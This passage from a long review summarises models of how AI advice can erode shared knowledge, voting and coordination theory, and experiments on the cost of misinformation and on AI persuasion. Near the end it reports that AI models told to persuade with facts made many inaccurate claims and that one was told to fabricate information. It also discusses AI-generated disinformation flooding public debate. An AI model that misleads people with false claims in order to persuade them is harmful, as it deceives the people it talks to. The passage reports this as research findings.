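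The long-run outcome depends on whether α − 1 is above or below 1/4. If it is above, any positive stock of knowledge grows or shrinks towards a single positive level, which AI advice lowers but not to zero. If it is below, zero is a stable level, and a community's stock shrinks to zero once it falls below a tipping point.

With α = 1.2, Σ² = 0.1, Y₀ = 0.5, c = 1, v = 0, w = 1, and λ chosen so that the stock rests at 2.70 without AI, the tipping point without AI is about 0.03. These values are illustrative and don't come from data. Advice of precision 0.05 lowers the resting level to about 2.1 and raises the tipping point to 0.07. Advice of precision 0.10 moves them to about 1.4 and 0.16. The two levels meet at a precision of about 0.14, and above that precision neither exists, so the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. Advice this precise is still mediocre, since it raises the chance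 of judging one's own case correctly only from 52% to 58%.

Such weak advice can do so much damage because α = 1.2 makes people's effort extremely responsive to its reward. For zero to be stable, a 10% fall in the reward has to cut effort by more than a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that the result depends entirely on this elasticity, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar never measure. They expect it to vary by occupation. Physicians, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine answers well. People may cut back much more where no one monitors their effort and they learn only to get a task done.

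Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, since they cite compulsory medical training as an institution that keeps effort steady. Under the model, the family doctors' association is therefore more likely to see its shared knowledge erode gradually than collapse.

The elasticity won't be easy to measure. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times and tracking how often their members publish explanations, documentation and solutions. They acknowledge that this would measure how visible contributions respond in the short run, whereas the model depends on how total effort responds in the long run.

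### Advice that is too accurate

More accurate advice always helps the person who receives it if general knowledge stays constant. But each improvement in accuracy helps less than the last, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains. Long-run welfare can therefore rise with accuracy up to a point and then fall.

A larger community shows the pattern clearly. With ten times as many people pooling what they learn and the other values unchanged, average payoff in the long run, as a share of the value of getting both estimates right, is:

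| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Long-run stock X | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| above about 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The best accuracy here is close to 0.3, but sometimes no amount of AI is beneficial. In the community a tenth of this size, even slightly informative advice lowers long-run welfare, from 0.47 without AI to 0.46 at a precision of 0.05. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem allows for this case because it places the best accuracy at zero or above.

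If AI advice can be too accurate, a regulator might deliberately make it less accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this as random noise added to each recommendation. In the larger community, noise of precision 0.75 would lower the precision of advice from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise long-run payoff from 0.53 to 0.59. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress AI advice completely until that knowledge recovered, then allow advice up to a permanent cap. This works only if enough general knowledge remains for it to recover without AI.

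The proof that this policy is optimal uses average welfare over an infinite future, so a moratorium of any finite length does not lower that average, even if worse advice harms patients in the meantime.

The cap also gives everyone a reason to cheat. While the others keep to a precision of 0.3, one person who secretly uses the unblurred advisor gets a payoff of 0.64 instead of 0.59. If everyone does this, everyone gets 0.53. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that enforcing a cap across countries would be very hard. They think professions could do more, since several already restrict the form that advice may take, and that usage warnings like those on medicines would be easier to introduce than a cap.

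They prefer to improve how people pool and check knowledge, which in the model raises welfare without making anyone's advice worse. The economist Thiemo Fetzer reaches a similar conclusion in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*. Fetzer argues that markets already reward personal predictions far more than replication and public reasoning, and wants universities, public agencies and communities to pay people to verify claims.

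### Groups that pool knowledge only among themselves

The model divides the population into "islands" of equal size. People on an island share everything they learn with later cohorts there and nothing with other islands. An island is much like a group that stops relying on the wider information environment and keeps its own records.

Smaller islands accumulate less general knowledge because fewer people contribute to each pool. With less knowledge to build on, each person also makes less effort. Suppose the doctors' association is the community that reached a stock of 2.70 without AI. It could pool its knowledge with nine similar associations, keep to itself, or split into two halves that don't communicate.

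| Size of the pool | Stock without AI | Stock with advice of precision 0.10 | Precision at which knowledge vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten associations | 6.9 | 5.8 | 0.56 |
| One association | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Half an association | 1.4 | 0 | 0.04 |

All three use the same advisor, but only the half association loses its general knowledge at a precision of 0.10. Its members still receive equally precise advice, but in the model they have no general knowledge with which to use it. Larger pools can keep their general knowledge with more precise AI advice, but in very large communities the tolerable precision rises only with the logarithm of their size.

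These figures include the losses from separation but not its main benefit. Every contribution in the model is honest and unbiased, so an island gains nothing by keeping outsiders' knowledge out. A real association might separate to avoid outside material full of fabricated trials. The model also doesn't allow an association to read what everyone else publishes while keeping its own findings private. A single association would lose less that way than by separating completely, but if all ten did it, each would again have only its own findings.

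A complete island does have one advantage, which is that it keeps the benefit of its members' learning. The association could keep up its own effort, for instance by requiring members to diagnose some cases without AI, and its own later members would get all the benefit. If an association shares with the world, its members do all the extra work under such a rule, but the association gets only a small part of the benefit.

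Fewer people now ask and answer questions on public sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other. A common objection to treating this as evidence of collapse, made by Kallel and El Louadi, is that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, company wikis and AI training data, in which case society has not lost the knowledge. But in the model, moving from one public forum to a thousand company wikis is itself a loss, because it replaces a large island with many small ones. The objection is stronger if AI companies learn from private chats and pass the lessons on to all their users. The pool of knowledge could then be larger than any public forum, although the company that owned it would decide who had access.

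### AI that produces knowledge itself

In the basic model, AI only gives personal advice. It doesn't help people pool what they know, and it doesn't discover anything itself. Acemoglu and colleagues relax both assumptions in extensions of the model.

If more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better, the effective size of the community grows with τ. In this version of the model, that size is I₀ + exp(ητ), where I₀ is the size before AI and η (eta) sets the speed of growth. Even then, people's declining effort leaves less and less to pool, so general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes perfectly accurate unless η is at least 1/(2(α − 1)). For α = 1.2 this threshold is 2.5, so each additional unit of precision would have to multiply the community's effective size by about twelve.

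AI can also add to general knowledge directly. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this synthetic data and add a constant, τ_syn, to λE in the recursion. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, and the earlier table for constant effort gives the levels where it settles instead. If AI supplies a flow of 1 and people supply nothing, the stock settles at 2.70, the same level as when people alone supplied that flow. With a flow of 0.2, it settles at 1.32.

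This extension holds τ_syn fixed while advice becomes more accurate, so better advice always lowers the stock. But the same progress in AI can raise both τ_syn and the accuracy of advice. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the stock could then grow as AI improves. They consider the basic model most vulnerable in its assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures biologists everywhere can use. AI could also make one person's effort more useful to others, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

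The model assumes that knowledge comes only from human effort, which is plainly wrong for mathematics in 2026. *The two spheres of knowledge production* (Pearce, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI systems can "dynamite-fish like hundreds of problems at a time". Their proofs are general knowledge in the model's sense, since anyone can build on a published theorem, but they don't depend on how hard the average mathematician is working.

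Tao also describes a loss that the model does capture. Mathematicians used to share lists of open problems, partly to give students something to work on. Now, he says, "people are reluctant to share their favorite problems" because someone with an AI may solve them first. AI has increased the supply of theorems while giving mathematicians a reason to pool less of what they know.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise expect AI to make real discoveries in games, algorithms and formal proofs, and to contribute less where checking is slow or expensive. An AI can propose a drug interaction in seconds, but doctors still need patients, time and records to find out whether it is real. The collapse argument therefore has to be judged field by field, and it is stronger for family medicine than for mathematics. *Cognitive Debt* (2026),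 a separate economic model, gives a reason to care about human skill even where AI makes discoveries. It treats people's ability to check AI output as a public good that shrinks when individuals practise less.

People can also produce general knowledge as their main job. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model because everyone in it is identical and short-lived, and no one's purpose is to preserve and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares people who do have that purpose to grandmothers, who, in the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's account of human evolution, used their experience to help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors do something similar when they write guidelines and train juniors. They don't do this to solve a case of their own, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do it.

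In the model, these specialists have the same effect as synthetic data. Without them, advice of precision 0.2 eliminates general knowledge in the single association. If specialists supplied a constant flow of 0.01, a hundredth of what members' effort supplied before AI, the stock would settle at about 0.55 instead of zero, a fifth of the original 2.70. The association would also have to keep paying the specialists and finding successors, who start out as juniors and learn by working through cases.

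Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar write in their introduction that AI depends on human knowledge as an input, but their equations keep τ the same however little people know. This simplification also makes their model more optimistic. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) instead models AI as getting worse as it trains on more of its own output. People in that model choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it at all, and welfare can fall below its level before AI existed.

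### AI systems trained on beliefs they have shaped

A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), studies how AI changes the spread of information that people already have. In its model, each person gets one unbiased but noisy observation at the start and no new evidence afterwards. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, as in the DeGroot model of learning.

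An AI system then joins the network. It computes a weighted average m(t) of everyone's beliefs and mixes it with its own previous output a(t):

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

A low ρ (rho) means the AI updates quickly. People mix its output into their beliefs, and the AI then trains on those beliefs. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The "learning gap" is the distance between that shared belief and the plain average of all the original observations, which is the best estimate available.

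Groups that mostly talk among themselves create such a gap even without AI. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, so its observations should carry two thirds of the weight. If people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority's share rises to 78%, and it approaches 80% as the groups separate further. An AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight always widens the gap if both groups rely on it equally. An AI that favours the minority narrows the gap only at intermediate levels of separation and widens it at low and high ones.

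Developers don't know exactly how separated the groups are or how much each relies on AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would improve learning across the whole plausible range of both. Some do if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it updates faster. A fast AI tracks beliefs that the majority and its own earlier answers have already distorted, then feeds them back to the population.

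This test is demanding because a set of weights fails if it does harm in even one plausible case, so a fast AI could fail and still help in most of them. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the proof also assumes that people are always more than four times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups, and in some cases more than forty times. No new evidence arrives in the model, so the result can't be used to judge the value of learning quickly about a new disease.

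People in the model also never adjust how much they rely on the AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average belief. Easy copying brought no lasting benefit in that simulation until people began relearning things for themselves whenever a copied answer failed.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. If doctors have first-hand evidence about drugs and farmers have it about crops, a local AI for each subject, trained on the group that knows it, improves learning about both. A global AI that uses the same training weights for everything does worse than the local ones on at least one subject, because weights that favour doctors on drugs also favour them on crops. Part of the local AIs' advantage comes from the assumption that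 their designers already know who is well informed about what, which is often hard to find out.

The result gives the doctors' association a reason to train a medical advisor on doctors' knowledge, but not to keep it private. Each local system in the model learns from specialised sources, but its answers reach both groups. The farmers learn about drugs from the doctors' AI, and the doctors learn about crops from the farmers' AI.

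## Models of group decisions when only some people are well informed

Even a group with an excellent AI advisor and plenty of shared knowledge is bound by decisions it makes jointly with other people. In an election, its members' votes count no more than anyone else's. In a bank run, what they know about the bank matters less than what they expect other depositors to do. Accurate private beliefs can lead to bad outcomes in both settings.

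### Voting and the jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters don't have to be equally reliable. In a very large electorate, their average accuracy only has to stay above one half.

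Suppose a town votes on whether to close a well that is in fact contaminated. Everyone wants to close a contaminated well and keep a clean one, so they disagree only about a fact. The family doctors and some of their neighbours, 30% of the voters in all, have a private filter and are right with probability 0.9. The other 70% read whatever reaches them, including AI-written articles from the well's owner, and are right with probability 0.45. Average accuracy is

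0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.585

so a large electorate almost always closes the well. If the owner's campaign works better and the others are right with probability only 0.30, the average becomes

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48

and the well probably stays open. With 1,000 voters, the right side wins a majority about 6% of the time. With 10,000, it wins less than once in a million votes. The filters work as well as before, and the people who own them would have decided correctly on their own.

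The result changes when average accuracy crosses one half. If voters with a filter are right with probability 0.9 and voters without one are right with probability q, average accuracy exceeds one half only when the share of voters with a filter is greater than (0.5 − q)/(0.9 − q).

| Accuracy of voters without a filter (q) | Share of filter owners needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 50% |

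Better information for the 30% isn't always enough to change the group's decision. If the other 70% are right with probability 0.30, perfect filters for the 30% would raise the group's average probability of being right from 0.48 to 0.51, just enough to close the well. But if the others are right with probability 0.10, perfect filters for the 30% bring the average only to 0.37, which is not enough.

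Few people would buy a filter just to vote better. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters are rational to stay ignorant, because learning about an issue takes effort and one vote almost never decides the result. Suppose a million people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side. The chance that they tie, letting one more voter decide the result, is about 1 in 1,250. If the right result is worth $1,000 to each voter, raising that one voter's chance of voting for it from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth about 32 cents to her. It is worth about $320,000 to the others combined, but she can't charge them for it. Doctors are better placed than most voters because they buy their advisor for work and can also use what they learn from it when they vote.

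### When voters make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption that voters err independently is unrealistic. Voters who never speak to one another will still make the same mistake if they read the same false report. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, add that people mostly form their political views in families and other groups rather than by private reflection.

Suppose the voters without filters are still right 45% of the time on average, but with probability 0.70 on the half of questions where public reporting is sound and 0.20 on the half where it misleads them. Counting the filter owners, average accuracy is 0.76 on the first half and 0.41 on the second. A large electorate then decides only half of all questions correctly, even though voters' average accuracy across all questions is still 0.585. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry summarizes this kind of result as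 "the group cannot beat the facts", where the facts include the evidence that voters share.

Filter owners can share errors too. If they all use the same AI advisor, they are all right 90% of the time and all wrong 10% of the time. When the others are right with probability 0.30, the right side gets 51% of the vote if the advisor is correct (30% from filter owners and 21% from the others) and 21% if it is incorrect.

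| What voters have in common | Electorate is right if the others average 0.45 | Electorate is right if the others average 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | almost always | almost never |
| One advisor for all filter owners | 90% | 90% |
| Public reporting that misleads on some questions | 50% | 40% |

The 40% in the last row comes from assuming that the others are right with probability 0.60 on two fifths of questions and 0.10 on the rest. Shared errors thus make a large electorate less reliable when it would otherwise succeed, but occasionally let it succeed when it would otherwise fail. Users of the shared advisor win a vote that they would lose with independent filters, because they vote as a bloc. But they win by only two points, and whoever controls the advisor can then decide the result.

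A group could leave the decision to members who are good at telling reliable information from unreliable information, much as governments leave drug approvals to regulators. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those without a vote could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest. Whoever controls the group's source of information could also propose their own experts.

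### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

Voters can act on their own beliefs without knowing anyone else's, but many other joint actions work only if people expect one another to take part. These actions depend on common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

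The game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. His definition uses a set of all the possible states of the world. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state that her information doesn't rule out. The test for common knowledge starts with the actual state and adds every state that someone in the group can't rule out. It then adds every state that someone couldn't rule out if one of those were the actual state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in all the states collected.

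In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that, for perfectly rational players, several rounds of "I know that you know" are a poor substitute for common knowledge. Suppose two clinics, North and South, prescribe a drug that is probably safe but may be dangerous. If the drug is safe, each clinic gains M when both carry on as usual. If it is dangerous, each gains M when both issue a public warning. A clinic that warns alone faces the manufacturer's lawyers and loses L, which is larger than M. In every other case a clinic gets nothing.

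North tests the drug. If the drug is dangerous, North's computer emails South's, which automatically confirms receipt. North's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε (epsilon) of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each clinic sees how many messages its computer sent and received.

If South receives nothing, the drug is probably safe, so South carries on as usual. Suppose North has sent South a message and received no confirmation. Either its own message got lost, with probability ε, or the confirmation did, with the slightly smaller probability (1 − ε)ε. South therefore more likely than not received nothing and is carrying on. Since L is larger than M, North doesn't risk warning alone. South reasons the same way if it received one message but no reply to its confirmation, because North has then probably received no confirmation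 and will stay silent.

The same argument applies at every step, so both clinics keep prescribing a drug that both know is dangerous, however many messages arrive. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which North keeps prescribing the drug when it is safe.

### A bank run and a disputed election

A bank run can start in a similar way. Suppose each depositor has $100 in a sound bank. Someone who withdraws early gets the $100 back. Someone who waits gets $105 if most others also wait, but nothing if most withdraw, because the bank then has to sell its loans at a loss. Waiting is better only if the chance that most others will wait is above 100/105, or about 95%.

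Suppose a fake video shows a bank's chief executive admitting that the bank is insolvent. Every depositor has a perfect filter and knows that the video is fake, but each thinks there is a 10% chance that most of the others will believe it and withdraw. That risk is enough to make everyone withdraw, so the bank fails even though nobody believed the video. The depositors knew too little about one another, and methods for making agreement visible are meant to provide that information.

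Deposit insurance protects the bank without changing what anyone believes about the video. If the insurer guarantees each depositor's $100, waiting pays either $100 or $105, which is never worse than withdrawing. Depositors no longer need to guess what the others think. But insuring one depositor wouldn't stop the run, so the bank is safe only if most depositors are insured.

Whether a party accepts an election loss also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Farrell and Han point out that a party leader who doesn't expect rivals to give up power after losing may refuse to do so too. Someone who wants to overturn a result can exploit such doubts, for example by dismissing genuine footage of the count as AI-generated, even if every official knows the count was honest.

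A model by the political scientist Michael Chwe shows how people who privately know enough can still fail to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry presents it as a model of revolt, but it also applies to four officials who know that a count was honest. Each is willing to say so in public only if at least three of the four do. Each official knows whether the people she talks to are willing, and everyone knows who talks to whom.

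Suppose the officials form a square, so that each talks to two neighbours but not to the official opposite. Each then knows of three willing people, including herself, which is enough. But she doesn't know whether the official opposite is willing. If not, her neighbours would each know of only two willing people and would stay silent. Because of this risk, she stays silent too, and so does everyone else.

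If three of the officials all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, the first three speak up. There are still only four links, but the three now have common knowledge that they are all willing. A meeting of the doctors' association could likewise lead its members to make a joint statement, but it couldn't get a whole country to accept an election result.

### What an informed minority can do

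Ignorance does much less damage to a vote than deception does. Voters who guess are right half the time, so their errors largely cancel out. If 9,500 people vote at random and 500 filter owners are right with probability 0.9, the right side wins more than 99.9% of the time. So Downs's rational ignorance is not enough to produce bad decisions. The informed minority loses only if something pushes the other voters towards the same wrong answer, as the well owner's articles did.

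An informed minority can have even more influence in a market, where money counts instead of votes. Informed traders move prices, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. A small, wealthy group that knows a bank is sound could buy its shares and so correct a false rumour. But the group may run out of money before people stop believing the rumour, and it loses its investment if depositors withdraw anyway.

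### Acting without common knowledge

Harvey Lederman's thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that philosophers and economists have overstated the importance of common knowledge. It discusses an older puzzle about two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. The usual argument is that no number of messages gives them common knowledge, so they never attack. Lederman imagines the generals telling their king that 17 messages weren't enough, and calls the conclusion absurd.

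A general only needs to be confident that the other will attack. If a completely reliable source told each of them separately that the other would attack, both could sensibly attack without knowing what the other knew. In the clinics' case, if the drug is dangerous, North should warn the public whenever it thinks the chance that South will also warn them is above L/(L + M). If the loss from a lone warning is twice the gain from a joint one, that chance has to be above two thirds. Most people would reach that level of confidence after a few confirmations, because they don't expect anyone to follow Rubinstein's reasoning to the end.

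Experiments partly support this view. According to Lederman, people do coordinate when they play the electronic mail game, but less often than when they can communicate openly. Public information therefore helps, though less than the theory predicts. The theory also allows for more coordination when the game is more realistic. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that if players choose whether to send messages, and sending and reading them reduces their payoffs, they can settle into a stable habit of coordinating after a few messages.

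Strict common knowledge may be impossible. *Contra common knowledge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that it never occurs in the real world. For example, many people miss any given featured post. Game theorists have a weaker version, common p-belief, in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. The p required depends on the stakes. Two friends can arrange to meet with a single text, because a friend who turns up alone loses only a little time, but the depositors need to be about 95% confident in one another.

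Lederman's argument therefore does without the infinite chain of knowledge, but people still depend on what others will do. A group can't keep the other depositors calm by improving its own beliefs about the bank.

### When people rely too much on public information

Public announcements help people coordinate, but they can also mislead them. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want their actions to fit the facts and to match what others do. Each person has some private information and sees a public signal. People use the public signal both to judge the facts and to infer what everyone else has seen, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

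The share of weight that people put on the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

where α (alpha) is the precision of the public signal, β (beta) is the precision of each person's private information, and r is how much they care about matching others, from 0 to 1. If α = 1, β = 10 and r = 0.8, people give the public signal a weight of 33%, although its precision justifies only 9%. The average squared error of their actions is 0.156, compared with 0.10 if there were no public signal at all.

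| Precision of the public signal (α) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.072 |

In this example, a public signal helps only if its precision is above 6. A popular AI advisor could have the same effect as a weak public signal if its users know that everyone else gets the same answer. Doctors might then follow its mediocre advice over their own better evidence, because they expect their colleagues to follow it.

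Svensson (2005), a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency. The model's equations support this, because a public signal does harm only if its precision is below β(2r − 1). That threshold is always less than β, the precision of each person's private information, so a public signal at least that precise is always better than none. The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people's actions match. This may be reasonable for investors trying to guess one another's trades, but it is wrong for depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a sound bank. A public source is therefore most dangerous when it is much less accurate than what people already know and agreement has little value in itself.

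### Common political knowledge

In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier apply these ideas to whole political systems. They distinguish common political knowledge, on which people in a society broadly agree, from contested political knowledge, on which they disagree. Democracies benefit from disagreement about policy but need agreement about how elections work, who the political actors are and whether votes count. Autocracies need agreement about who is in charge and benefit when citizens don't know how many others oppose the regime or which groups might join forces.

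The distinction is meant to explain why the same disinformation can stabilise Russia and destabilise the United States. Confusion about who is real and who supports whom makes it harder both to organise an opposition and to run a democracy. Farrell and Schneier's longer paper, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), concludes that democracies are vulnerable to attackers who "flood" public debate. Cheap synthetic content would suit such attacks, because they could succeed without anyone believing a particular lie.

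Their main example of the opposite effect is Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government required public displays of support, so citizens couldn't tell how many others hated the regime. Facebook made it easier for them to find out and, after an incident sparked a protest, to organise mass demonstrations. This fits Chwe's model well, but a single case chosen to illustrate a theory can't show how much Facebook contributed.

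Farrell and Schneier's account is mostly argument. They don't measure common political knowledge or test whether a disinformation campaign reduced it, and in a later paper, *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, they call their initial account "necessarily limited". They also use "common knowledge" more loosely than Aumann. People can broadly agree that votes count without knowing that others agree, so a survey could find that nearly everyone trusts a count even though each person suspects that the others don't. Farrell and Han are similarly cautious about AI, and describe its effects on how citizens organise as a research agenda.

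### Media made for one person

People often infer what others know from things everyone has seen, such as a front page or a televised result. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a near future in which AI generates everything a person reads and watches for that person alone. In this future, Maya hears a colleague mention a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but hers was generated for her, and she doesn't ask whether it was the same film. AI agents also rewrite every message between colleagues in the recipient's preferred style.

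Sarkar mainly argues that people whose experiences have little in common may come to mean different things by the same words, while AI translation hides the misunderstanding by keeping conversations smooth. The scenario also threatens common knowledge more directly. If Maya reads an accurate report of an election result but knows that everyone's news is personalized, she has little reason to think that others have read the same thing. An advisor that gives each user accurate but personalized answers could therefore improve private beliefs while weakening common knowledge.

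*Filter Babel* offers no evidence that this is happening. Sarkar calls it a thought experiment and describes its central hypothesis as "testable in principle". Researchers could pair people who have long used personalised AI media, let AI mediate their conversations, and check whether they draw different conclusions from exchanges both think they understood. Sarkar also accepts that wars, pandemics and economic shocks would still be shared events, and that a personal AI tutor could make people better at judging evidence than broadcast media did.

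Sarkar suggests that AI systems occasionally give many users some of the same material, using settings anyone can inspect. This could restore part of what a front page provides, since users would know that others had seen the same item. But Sarkar notes that they might still interpret it differently.

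## Experiments on the cost of spreading falsehoods and of correcting them

In the vote on the contaminated well, the informed voters lose if the owner's campaign misleads enough of the others. They could run their own campaign, but whether they can afford it depends on how much it costs to move someone towards the truth compared with away from it. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, equal budgets should buy about equal influence. According to a popular saying, however, the side with the facts is at a tenfold disadvantage.

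### Brandolini's claim and its four costs

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini watched a journalist argue with former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi on television and concluded that refuting nonsense takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. According to the blog post *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the idea spread after a picture of one of his presentations appeared on Twitter in 2014.

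Brandolini's remark was a pointed joke, not a measurement, and "energy" covers several kinds of effort. The University of Sydney's *Bulldust assymetry factor in fake news* (2022) separates how fast a falsehood spreads from how long it takes to correct. A finer division is more useful to a group with a budget. If the well's owner publishes an article claiming that the town laboratory mixed up its samples, the doctors have to write a reply, find out what happened at the laboratory, get the reply to the people who read the article, and change their minds back.

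| Cost | Who has to pay it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the message | Both sides | Much cheaper for both |
| Checking the facts | Only the side that wants to be right | Cheaper where the evidence is already online |
| Reaching the audience | Both sides, but the owner already knows who read the article | Little |
| Changing minds | Both sides | Cheaper for both |

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to check some claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. At ten minutes per claim, one person working full-time would have needed about 39 years. But an AI can't look up information that nobody has gathered, such as what happened at a laboratory whose staff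 haven't been asked.

Reaching people is still expensive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a persuasive chatbot conversation cost about $0.05 in computing, but $3.68 including the advertising needed to bring a voter to the chatbot. Persuading one voter this way cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning.

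These figures imply a smaller ratio than Brandolini's. Suppose both sides use chatbots, and the doctors' chatbot needs ten times as much computing because it checks everything it says. Each of its conversations would cost $4.13 instead of $3.68, only 12% more. The parameter θ in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the relative cost of a lie, leaves out the cost of reaching an audience, so it exaggerates the liar's advantage when both sides have to pay to reach one.

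The disadvantage returns when someone has to do new checking for a small audience. If a fresh water test costs $2,000, that is 20 cents per person for 10,000 voters but $40 per person for a street of 50. Answering an opponent who invents a different falsehood for every street can therefore cost much more than answering one who repeats a single lie, and AI makes the different falsehoods cheap to produce. One good test might still refute many of them, since most contradict the same fact.

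The cost of reaching an audience also depends on whom a group wants to protect. The doctors' association can email a correction to its members for almost nothing. To reach those members' patients and neighbours, it has to pay for their attention or find a way to attach the correction to the falsehood itself, as crowd-written notes on social media posts do.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Most experiments have measured what it takes to change people's minds. In three 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

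The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. No other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals, produced as large a gain. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

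The fact-checking AI rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This doesn't show that lying persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, false claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

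The results allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive power a persuader loses by being honest. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, using about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. If an honest AI left out those six or seven inaccurate claims, and each had added 0.3 points, it would lose about 2 of the 15.9 points. The 0.3 figure comes from a correlation, so the real loss could differ, but an honest side with a good AI would apparently keep most of its persuasive power.

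Neither the doctors nor the well's owner needs the largest models, because both could copy a method that Hackenburg and colleagues used to improve a small one. They took Llama 3.1-8B, which anyone can download, and had a second AI choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

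*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Two campaigns with equal budgets could therefore get different results if one has access to a more persuasive model.

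### Human experts against AI

A group that relies on people to argue its case is at a disadvantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations in which either an AI or a person tried to persuade a participant. In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI shifted participants' opinions by about 13 points.

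| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
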